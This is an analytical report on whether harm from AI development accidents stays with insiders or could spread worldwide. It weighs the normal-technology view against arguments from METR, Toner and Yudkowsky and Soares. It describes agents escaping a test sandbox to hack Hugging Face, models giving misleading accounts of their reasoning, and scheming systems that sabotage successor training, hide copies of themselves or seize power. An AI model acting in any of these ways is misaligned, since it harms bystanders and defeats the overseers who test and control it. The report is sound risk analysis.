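# Whether Harm from Development Accidents Stays with Insiders and Test Sites

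## What a development accident is and how its reach is measured

A development accident is unintended harm from a technology while people are still building or testing it, before routine use begins. Rockets, aircraft and many other machines have had such accidents, and most of the dead were engineers, crew members or people nearby. Researchers disagree about whether that record is a good guide to artificial intelligence. If it is, a serious accident with an unreleased AI system would mainly hurt the company that built it and perhaps its neighbours, but otherwise it could harm people all over the world.

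A rocket that explodes on its pad can kill the launch crew, but its fuel burns once and the fragments come down within a few kilometres, so people in other countries are in no danger. If a virus leaves a laboratory inside one infected technician, people on another continent can fall ill some weeks later. A virus is self-spreading, meaning that it can make more of itself after release, as can an insect or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). How far it travels therefore has little to do with how much of it leaked. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that AI will spread slowly and stay controllable as electricity and the internet did. On that view, an AI accident would be much more like the rocket explosion than the virus leak.

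In this report, insiders are people who work on the technology or take part in the test, such as engineers, crew members and volunteers in a drug trial. Bystanders are people harmed by an accident who had no part in the project, whether they live near the test site or far away. The reach of an accident is how far from the test its harm extends. Worldwide harm means death or serious damage on several continents from a single accident.

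### What counts as an accident, and as development

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 study of high-risk industries, that complexity makes some failures inevitable and that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident. According to a *Book Review* written for a course at Ohio University, Perrow defines an accident as an unintended and unfortunate event that does more than trivial damage to people or objects and disrupts the system in which it happens. Damage that stays within one part or unit, such as a valve or a steam generator, is usually only an "incident". This scale suits a power station but is less useful for measuring reach, because a laboratory can leak a virus and keep working normally.

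Harm counts as a development accident only if it is unintended. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists three dangers from a powerful model that the public cannot use. Outsiders might steal it and do harm with it, employees might misuse it, or the system might pursue goals that nobody meant it to have. Only the last of these is an accident. A thief's attack may be just as destructive, but it is deliberate, so the safety record of rocket tests is little guide to that risk.

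Harm that the testers expected and accepted is also not a development accident. *Book Review* explains that Perrow left ordinary pollution from burning coal and oil out of the study for the same reason, since the damage is diffuse and happens by design. Nausea in a drug trial is expected harm if the doctors warned the volunteers about it. Classification is harder when a test does the kind of harm its planners expected, but far more of it. Planners of an atmospheric bomb test expect some fallout, but the 1954 explosion at Bikini Atoll was much larger than they had calculated, and fallout came down on inhabited islands. In such cases, it makes sense to count only the excess harm as a development accident.

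The other boundary of the definition is early routine use. An airliner that crashes in its first month of passenger service has not had a development accident, even if another year of testing would have exposed the flaw. Chernobyl is harder to classify. Tests of a new safety system helped to produce the 1986 meltdown, but the reactor had already been supplying electricity for more than two years. A strict reading of the definition excludes it. Including it because a test set it off adds a case in which contamination crossed many borders, so the choice affects how far harm from development accidents seems to spread.

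### Perrow's four classes of victim

Perrow sorted accident victims by their relation to the system. First-party victims operate it. Second-party victims are staff with no control over it and users such as passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, and fourth-party victims are foetuses and future generations, usually harmed by toxic chemicals or radiation.

Suppose a shipyard is running the first trial of an experimental nuclear-powered ferry, with thirty invited guests aboard, when a coolant pipe bursts. Steam kills two engineers at the reactor controls, who are first-party victims, and scalds a cook and several guests, who are second-party victims. The wind carries radioactive dust over the harbour town, and the residents who breathe it in are third-party victims. Some of them are pregnant, and years later some of their children develop leukaemia. Those children are fourth-party victims.

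The engineers, the cook and the guests are insiders, and everyone in the town is a bystander. The two schemes do not match exactly. A truck driver who delivers materials to a chemical plant is a second-party victim in Perrow's scheme. If the plant were a prototype, however, the driver would count as a bystander, because the driver would be neither working on the technology nor taking part in the test.

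We separate these groups because they differ in whether they consented to the risk and whether they benefit from it. The engineers and guests more or less chose to be on the ferry, though *Book Review* rightly notes that unemployed people may take a dangerous job without feeling free to refuse it. The town made no such choice, and children not yet born get nothing from the ferry but bear much of the harm. Perrow also expected the number of people at risk to rise steeply from operators to future generations, while their compensation for the risk and their knowledge of it fell.

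### Who, how far and how many

Perrow's classes describe who was harmed, but not how many people were harmed or how far away they were. An accident can rank high on one of these three measures and low on another. The unborn child in the harbour town belongs to the class most remote from the project, but is perhaps a kilometre from the ship. A volunteer who takes an experimental drug, flies home to another continent and dies there counts as one insider death, ten thousand kilometres from the clinic. A test aircraft that falls on a block of flats beside the runway may kill a hundred bystanders, all of them close to the test site.

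The number of deaths depends heavily on circumstance. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on Perrow's theory, gives several examples from plants in ordinary operation. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England devastated the plant and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in and most of the townspeople were away shopping. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on Bhopal's scale, because the other necessary conditions were missing. Such a disaster takes a large volume of poison, the wrong wind and a population close by in flimsy housing, with no warning and too little emergency help.

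A low death toll may reflect a safe design, or the accident may have happened on a Saturday, when fewer people were at work. Reach is a steadier measure because it depends more on what carries the harm, though weather and warning affect it too. The gas at Bhopal could not have killed people on another continent no matter when it leaked, but an infectious virus could, even if it usually died out in the first household.

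Harm counts as worldwide only if it is serious and spreads far. Bhopal was terrible but local, so it does not qualify. Neither would a stray program that printed a harmless message on screens in forty countries. This standard is far higher than Perrow's. *Normal Accidents* is about systems that can kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple many more lives, and a catastrophe of that kind can happen within a single town.

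### How an AI model gets from training to release

When testing stops and service starts is fairly clear for a rocket but much less clear for an AI model, so the model's stages need explaining.

Developing an AI model starts with training. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They usually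 alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do. Developers run many evaluations before release, some of them with safeguards off. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disabled certain safeguards for its cybersecurity evaluations so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. The practice is reasonable, but it means that a developer may be running a model with the fewest restraints when it knows the least about that model.

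Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including a model not yet released to the public. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes how it may last a few weeks or for the model's whole life, and may involve any department from personnel to research. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* puts the end of GPT-4's pre-training about seven months before release, and adds that companies now tend to release models fairly quickly after training and evaluations, largely because of competition. Internal use can still be heavy when the wait is shorter, because developers increasingly use their most capable models for AI research itself, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out.

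The internal version of a model can also differ from the one that customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, report that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Unlike the customer version, an internal system may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs.

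An accident during internal use of an unreleased model has to count as a development accident here, because the dispute about AI accidents is over what could happen before the public has the system. Excluding internal use would leave out a long period when the model is heavily used. Kwon and Casper do not consider internal use part of development, because the model is already performing tasks and generating value, whereas development is the period when a tool is not yet operational. Their distinction makes sense for regulators, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly names internal use when it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks.

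Release is the last stage, and it may happen in steps, so the phrase "before release" is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided against making its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 9 June it launched one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in a similar way in November, after its own engineers had used the new model on large software migrations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

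The stages also overlap, and the same model can be in training, under evaluation and in use in the same week. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account that its staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training.

### Agents, sandboxes and the place where a test happens

Many of the systems now under test are AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers add software, known as scaffolding, that turns some of the text into actions such as opening a web page, running a program or saving a note. The result goes back to the model as new input, the model produces the next step, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. An agent can therefore do damage by running a destructive command itself, whereas a command suggested by a chatbot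 does no damage unless a person runs it.

To keep such actions from affecting anything outside, testers put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes a controlled environment that gives a program only essential permissions and usually denies it access to the file system or the network. A sandbox is therefore mostly software and settings, and it can have flaws like any other software. In July 2026, for example, agents under test at OpenAI got out of one and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

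The computers sit in data centres, buildings full of powerful networked servers that people use remotely. Some developers train models on their own machines, and others rent time on somebody else's. Nobody needs to stand near an AI model the way a launch crew stands near a rocket, and the engineers running a test may be in another city. Who is at risk depends on which other computers the system can reach and who owns them, and hardly at all on distance from the data centre. An agent that damages another company's server two metres away in the next rack has harmed a bystander, whereas damage to its developer's own server overseas harms an insider.

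Geographical reach still matters for worldwide harm, since people on several continents would have to suffer. The time it takes to stop the system also matters. Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for the graver case of a system outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If operators need two days to find a stray agent and shut it down, they have lost control for two days in the broad sense, but not in the report's sense if a way to stop the agent was clear throughout.

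## The case that harm stays local: AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform economies over several decades, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Most of the essay is about the pace of that change and what governments should do. It has very little on development accidents, so readers have to piece together the case that such accidents would stay local from remarks on other subjects.

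### From invention to diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the progress of a technology into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which sometimes happens only after firms have reorganised and laws have changed.

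The later stages can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Paul David's research on electrification, which found that the full productivity gains appeared about 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and trained workers differently. Delay is especially likely where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals have reason to be wary of newer methods. Epic's sepsis detection tool seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

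A model that nobody outside the company uses has not gone far through these stages. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor could write that they saw benefits and risks "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They wrote this in a passage about how fast AI research might go, to explain why the pace does not matter much. They put the point more strongly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025), where they dropped the word "primarily" and wrote that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

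One of their examples helps explain why they give deployment so much weight. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and, by misbehaving, causes a catastrophic loss of data. It can do that only because people have put it on all those devices. In a laboratory, the same faulty agent could destroy data on only a few test machines. It would be just as capable but have far less of what they call power, the ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but think people can still prevent it from acquiring dangerous power.

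### Why they expect developers to catch faults early

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody lets a system make consequential decisions until it has handled minor ones reliably. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars have gone through this process slowly, taking more than two decades to improve because safety limited how much developers could expand driving from one round to the next.

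Engineers can also limit the damage while they look for faults. They can give a system access only to what its task requires (least privilege), or add a circuit breaker that halts it at a preset threshold. These are forms of control, which are supposed to work even if the system behaves badly. Alignment means training the system to act as its developers and users intend. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

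This reasoning is more convincing for shop robots than for AI agents. The robot does little harm in its first test because one robot in one shop cannot do much. An AI agent can do much more if it can reach the internet, so the argument works only if the first test is a safe place to fail. Tests also miss problems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention "Sydney", the early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

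### If an agent escapes

The 2025 essay considers an AI agent that escapes and makes copies of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a case of misalignment, and they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before further measurements in 2025 settled the question. They would defend against a misaligned system mainly by making its surroundings harder to damage, through better cybersecurity and sturdier critical infrastructure.

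Narayanan went further in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published the same month with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. They disagreed about how much warning the world would get of a dangerous system. Narayanan said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and reproduce, and that safety should not rely on this being difficult. He still predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". This is probably the strongest form of the view. Since Narayanan already assumes that an agent can get out of a sandbox, a critic has to show that it could do great damage once it was out.

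Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a laboratory could produce an extremely capable system on its own. They explained why in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk later in 2025 with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They think developers could build AI that matches top humans at virtually everything only through a feedback loop with the real world. If so, such a system would have been in use outside the laboratory for some time rather than first appearing as an unreleased prototype. But an accident may not require such broad ability. A system that was poor at most jobs but extremely good at breaking into computers might do plenty of harm.

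Their critics reply that AI companies are themselves part of the real world. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI 2027 team at the AI Futures Project, points out that these companies are among the first to adopt their own models and have few of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. Narayanan took a version of this point seriously, telling Cotra that his views would change substantially if companies' internal records showed AI systems quickly gaining authority over broad areas of work, such as procurement and large sums of money. He and Kapoor also admit, in a footnote to their guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong. They think this more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors.

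### What "locally" means in the case of nuclear power

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to a claim about how far harm spreads when they discuss competition between countries. They argue that if a country fails to regulate AI adoption properly, the resulting accidents will do damage "primarily locally", so countries have no obvious reason to race each other towards lower standards. They compare this with nuclear power, where "safety impacts were felt locally" and the technology met a powerful backlash in many countries. "Locally" here means within the country that took the risk, so an accident that did damage across France would count as local if France had adopted the system. The passage is also about AI already in use, so it is weak evidence about accidents during testing.

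Even for nuclear power, the remark is only partly right, and the paper cites nothing to support it. It fits the roughly 30 people who died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, who were plant staff and emergency workers. But fallout also landed on hill farms in Wales, and the British authorities restricted sheep sales from some of them until 2012. The backlash does not fit very well either. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 after the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors sooner after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

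### The argument from past test accidents

The record of test accidents suggests a more direct argument:

1. When earlier technologies failed in testing, almost all the people harmed were insiders or bystanders near the test site.
2. AI systems under development resemble those technologies in the respects that kept the harm close to the test.
3. So when AI systems fail in testing, almost all the people harmed will be insiders or bystanders close to the test.

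Neither the first premise nor the conclusion comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their 2025 essay has no figures on deaths in testing. It discusses the self-driving programmes at Uber and Cruise as evidence that careless companies lose out in the market, since Uber had to sell its unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. The essay cites no one who has defended the argument by counting who died in tests.

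"AI as Normal Technology," the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, does state something like the second premise. At the end, it assumes that AI and past technologies are "sufficiently similar" for well-established patterns to apply, unless specific evidence points the other way. But the pattern it names is diffusion, and a technology can spread through society as slowly as earlier ones did while its accidents spread further. Offices took years to adopt email, but a computer worm could get through the same machines in hours. Anyone who applies this assumption to test accidents needs a separate reason to think the harm would travel no further than it did with past technologies.

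The argument from the record treats rocket and aircraft tests as a reference class for AI tests. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe, partly because there is "no useful reference class" for it, meaning no set of similar past events from which to work out a rate. Insurers, by contrast, can price car cover because there have been millions of car accidents. A defender could say that the record supports only a rough expectation that harm usually stays close, not a number. That seems fair, but a regulator could not use that expectation to work out how often harm will spread.

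The word "close" also needs a different meaning here, because physical distance hardly matters for an AI system. The conclusion should be that a failed test will hurt the developer and the owners of any other machines the system can reach. There may be no other owners if the sandbox is sound and has no network connection, but if the system has open internet access they could be almost anyone, and the conclusion is no longer very reassuring.

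The point about power is probably the best support for the second premise. An AI system under test can damage only what it has access to, and developers can keep that access small. A rocket's damage is limited by its fuel, which runs out whether or not the launch crew were careful, whereas a sandbox works only if somebody has set it up properly and fixed its flaws. The comparison with rockets therefore holds only if AI companies take precautions.

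### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in September, after AI agents under test at several organisations had got into outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they concede that the 2025 essay paid too little attention to safety risks during development and evaluation, and that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also say they underplayed jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

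The first of these concessions is hard to reconcile with their guide's flat statement that risks appear when AI is deployed and not when it is developed. The original essay's weaker claim, that risks appear "primarily" at deployment, could still be true. Their position had already shifted somewhat by the time of the joint statement in Asterisk, where they agreed that evaluations often miss misalignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also wanted independent auditors to assess systems during training, which would make little sense if nothing could go wrong before release.

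Kapoor and Narayanan's current view of cybersecurity may matter even more to whether harm reaches outsiders. A sepsis tool cannot hurt a patient until a hospital decides to use it, and their theory of diffusion describes how slowly institutions make such decisions. But an agent can break into a company's computers even if the company never adopted it. They now call cyberoffence an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. In 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that he saw no evidence of the balance shifting from defenders to attackers, but that such a shift would persuade him that some level of AI capability might call for slowing down. He and Kapoor now think it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance, and although they are not certain, they think the evidence justifies urgent action.

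Kapoor and Narayanan still hold much of this view. They think that extra spending on control will do more good than extra spending on alignment, and that the way to make AI safe is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They also still predict that small incidents will come before large ones, and say the agents involved in incidents to date were far from causing serious harm.

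The claim about known methods somewhat supports the idea that test accidents can be kept small, because it means OpenAI could have avoided this one without a scientific breakthrough. But known methods only prevent harm if companies use them. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan did not consider control particularly hard. They now call it an unsolved problem and say control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

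These concessions don't settle how far the harm from a test could extend. Someone can accept that accidents will happen before release and still expect them to stay small. In 2025 the main reason to expect this was that an unreleased system had not yet spread through society. Now it is that agents can't yet do serious damage and that companies could contain them if they tried. Agents may become able to do serious damage as they improve, and containment depends on what companies do.

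Narayanan and Kapoor originally presented their view as a description of AI, a prediction about it and a prescription for how to treat it. On accidents before release, it is now mainly a prescription. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies are run, so that staff use the control methods researchers have already developed.

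## The case that an AI system could do worldwide harm before release

Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that an AI system can do harm before release, but they expect the harm to stay small if companies take precautions. Other writers think that an unreleased model could hurt people on several continents and that the release date has little to do with when the danger starts.

### Why a test before release can come too late

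Car makers crash-test prototypes before selling a car because its riders are the people most at risk. Toy companies check for choking hazards for much the same reason. In its January 2025 post, METR argued that relying on testing before release makes sense for AI only if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. A company that merely owns a powerful model, or uses it in-house, can endanger people who have never heard of it.

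A model can also remain dangerous after its developer stops using it. The company can take it off the internet to stop customers from misusing it, and can forbid its own staff to run it, but somebody could still steal the weights. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than release. It compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone has a product to sell.

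A stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, but developers rarely leave a new model in storage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

### Theft of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers, where the developer cannot switch it off. The thief can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training. The victims could be anywhere. A criminal gang could use the model to attack hospitals in many countries, or a terrorist group could use it to help make a virus. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on the security of unreleased models, lists faster cyberattacks and novel pandemics as possible results.

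The research institute RAND rates AI security on a scale from level 1, which stops only amateurs, to level 5, which is for companies that are priority targets of a state's hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which is good enough against criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not against states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between levels 2 and 3, and both figures are outsiders' estimates. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also think current defences are probably too weak to stop a state.

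There is demand for the technology. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused AI companies in China of copying American models by distillation, which means training another model on their answers. Distillation requires the ability to query the original model, so anyone who wants to copy an unreleased one must first gain access to the developer's internal systems.

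Fortune (2026) reported that a few members of a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group combined this person's login with details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group could use the model but had not copied its weights, so Anthropic could still lock them out. The incident is therefore weak evidence about theft, though it suggests that one contractor's login can be enough to reach a model the public cannot use.

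Most thieves would not want to do worldwide harm. A state that stole a model for commercial or military advantage would have its own banks on the internet and its own population to protect from a virus. This makes catastrophe after a theft less likely, but the state might not keep the model to itself. A second thief could steal it, or an official could leak it, and then anyone might have it.

Companies can also make theft harder. RAND points out that they can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas the research ideas behind a model are in documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND thinks practical steps would substantially cut the risk of theft even for those ideas.

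### Misuse by staff

An employee could misuse a model without stealing it. METR worries that staff might do so for ideological or practical reasons, and that a few people could decide in secret how to use a very powerful model. Such an employee may well have a version that complies with any request, and could use it from California to attack a power grid in another hemisphere.

The misuse could also be company policy. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, warns that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself in-house could gain unprecedented economic and political power. The usual defences against a rogue employee would be little help, because the managers who run those defences would be the ones misusing the model.

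There is little evidence for this channel. METR gives no example, and an employee who tried it would have to get past colleagues and activity logs. But trusted staff have done such things in other fields. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. All five were in the United States, partly because anthrax very rarely spreads between people. An employee with an AI model that could design a contagious virus would not face that limit.

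If an AI system were stolen or misused by staff, great skill at hacking or at designing pathogens would be enough for it to cause worldwide harm. It would not need to have goals of its own or be better than people at most things.

### The system's own actions

Unlike theft and misuse, an AI agent's pursuit of a goal its developers never intended can lead to development accidents. According to METR, such an agent might sabotage further AI research, copy its weights to computers outside the company, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before the company has run its release tests.

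Those plans require a highly capable agent, but a worldwide accident might not. Suppose a developer is training an agent to find security holes and rewards it for every machine it gets into. A misconfigured sandbox lets the agent reach the internet, where it finds a flaw in a common make of router. Its exploit also crashes one in ten of the routers it attacks. By the time an engineer notices the next morning, a hospital in Brazil, a port in the Netherlands and thousands of other places have lost their connections. The agent has no plan to hurt anyone and makes no copies of itself, but the harm spreads around the world because the same router software is in use everywhere.

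That agent would have to be very good at hacking, but current models are already good enough to worry the people who build them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had revealed the potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure, and that serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, the port has lost control once it cannot unload ships, even though no AI system has taken control of anything. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI can cause such losses even if it is far less capable than superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

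METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents in use at leading developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They described internal models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests and that sometimes wrote misleading accounts of their reasoning. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many of their colleagues agree.

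After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Linch argued in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the most powerful and least guarded models will always be inside the companies that make them. Sceptics tend to blame the people running the tests, and one reader replied that the agents had got out only because the test environment was open enough to let them, which was no sign of autonomy. This may be a fair objection to the word "autonomous", but outsiders are in no less danger if the cause is a careless engineer, and the router accident also began with somebody's mistake.

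A harder objection to answer is that operators might shut down a stray agent before the damage grew. A shutdown would help a great deal in a slow accident, but much less if most of the damage happened on the first night.

### Flaws and sabotage passed on to successor models

Developers use AI models to help build the next ones, so a fault in one model can end up in its successor. Suppose an internal model grades a new model's practice answers and scores confident ones slightly too high. The new model learns to sound sure when it is guessing, and doctors in fifty countries later rely on it. Because the developer would serve the same weights to every customer, patients in all fifty countries would be exposed to the fault. This kind of accident requires neither a very capable system nor bad intent.

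*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, describes how a "scheming" AI system might alter the way a company trains its models, hide copies of itself and gain power until people could hardly intervene. A scheming system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents. People would then oversee less of that research, and might find any damage hard to notice and expensive to undo.

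A release test ought to help most here, because the developer can test the successor before releasing it. I expect it to catch many ordinary flaws. It is less reliable against sabotage, because a capable saboteur would choose faults that the tests miss, and the same internal models may be writing and grading the tests.

The timing also weakens the argument that this channel could cause worldwide harm before release. The fault would arise during development, but most of the victims would be customers of a finished product, so under a strict definition their injuries would not be a development accident. Harm could come before release, however, if an agent used a sabotaged successor to escape from the laboratory.

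### Toner on what companies do behind closed doors

In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, published in Fortune a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Toner (2026) pointed out that the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies widely released their most advanced models. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks this focus on release is misplaced because it ignores how heavily companies use the same models beforehand. The public knew about the break-in only because OpenAI and Hugging Face both chose to disclose it.

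Toner would regulate AI companies more like industries whose internal work is dangerous. Governments already oversee what happens inside pathogen laboratories and chemical plants, as well as what those places sell. As a first step, she suggests running the existing release tests every quarter on a company's best model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Later, governments might adopt the practice of "resident examiners" from finance, where regulators have desks inside the big banks.

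She overstates the gap somewhat if her claim extends beyond the United States, since the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. But even when a law covers a model, officials may know little about how the company uses it. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers and the public still cannot see enough of companies' internal use to measure or govern its risks.

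Toner also wrote that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such an incident, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that known control methods would have stopped this one. They may be talking about different problems. Agents often meet the goals people give them in unintended ways, sometimes by cheating, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent that. But a sandbox with no working route to the internet would have kept the cheating inside. Toner's case for oversight holds even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, because somebody has to check that companies use those control methods.

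Her argument has become more important as companies hold models back. Google said in September 2026 that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Internal use, which used to last a few months, could then continue indefinitely. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back may even increase the risks from misaligned systems and from concentrated power, partly because outsiders learn less about what the models can do.

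### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first real trial

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most extreme version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that methods for controlling an AI system more capable than people must work on the first real trial, because failure would leave nobody to try again.

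*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a companion page to the book, argues that earlier tests cannot settle the matter. Suppose you want to make your co-worker Bob dictator of the country, and you test him by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still remove him, but that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI system weak enough to test safely is in the same position as Bob in the town. Developers could trick it into believing it had real power, but a system they can fool is less capable than the one they are worried about.

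Their argument needs at least four premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI system, or a group of them, that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.
2. Methods that worked on weaker systems will probably fail on this one, because it will have new abilities and new options.
3. If the methods fail, the system will act on its opportunity and succeed.
4. The result will be so bad that people cannot recover and try again.

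The first premise requires a far more capable AI system than the router accident does. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the idea to the first point, "if there is one", at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity. The second and third premises are also in dispute. According to Lawfare's review of the book, it is an open question how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned system would win.

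The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's story of how a superintelligent AI might win. The AI releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people then depend on the AI for cures. The virus would spread the harm to every continent, wherever the laboratory was.

The argument does not require an AI system to improve itself quickly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, notes that the AI in this story cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost power. The argument applies to harm before release only if the first system capable of worldwide harm is still inside a company when it gets its opportunity. That seems quite likely if developers keep using their best models internally first.

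*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the second premise. It proposes that developers avoid any large jump in capability. They would first train agents on research tasks that take a human expert a year, where people can still check that the agents follow instructions. Those agents would then build a system that people could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the AI labour available for checking would grow as the work got harder.

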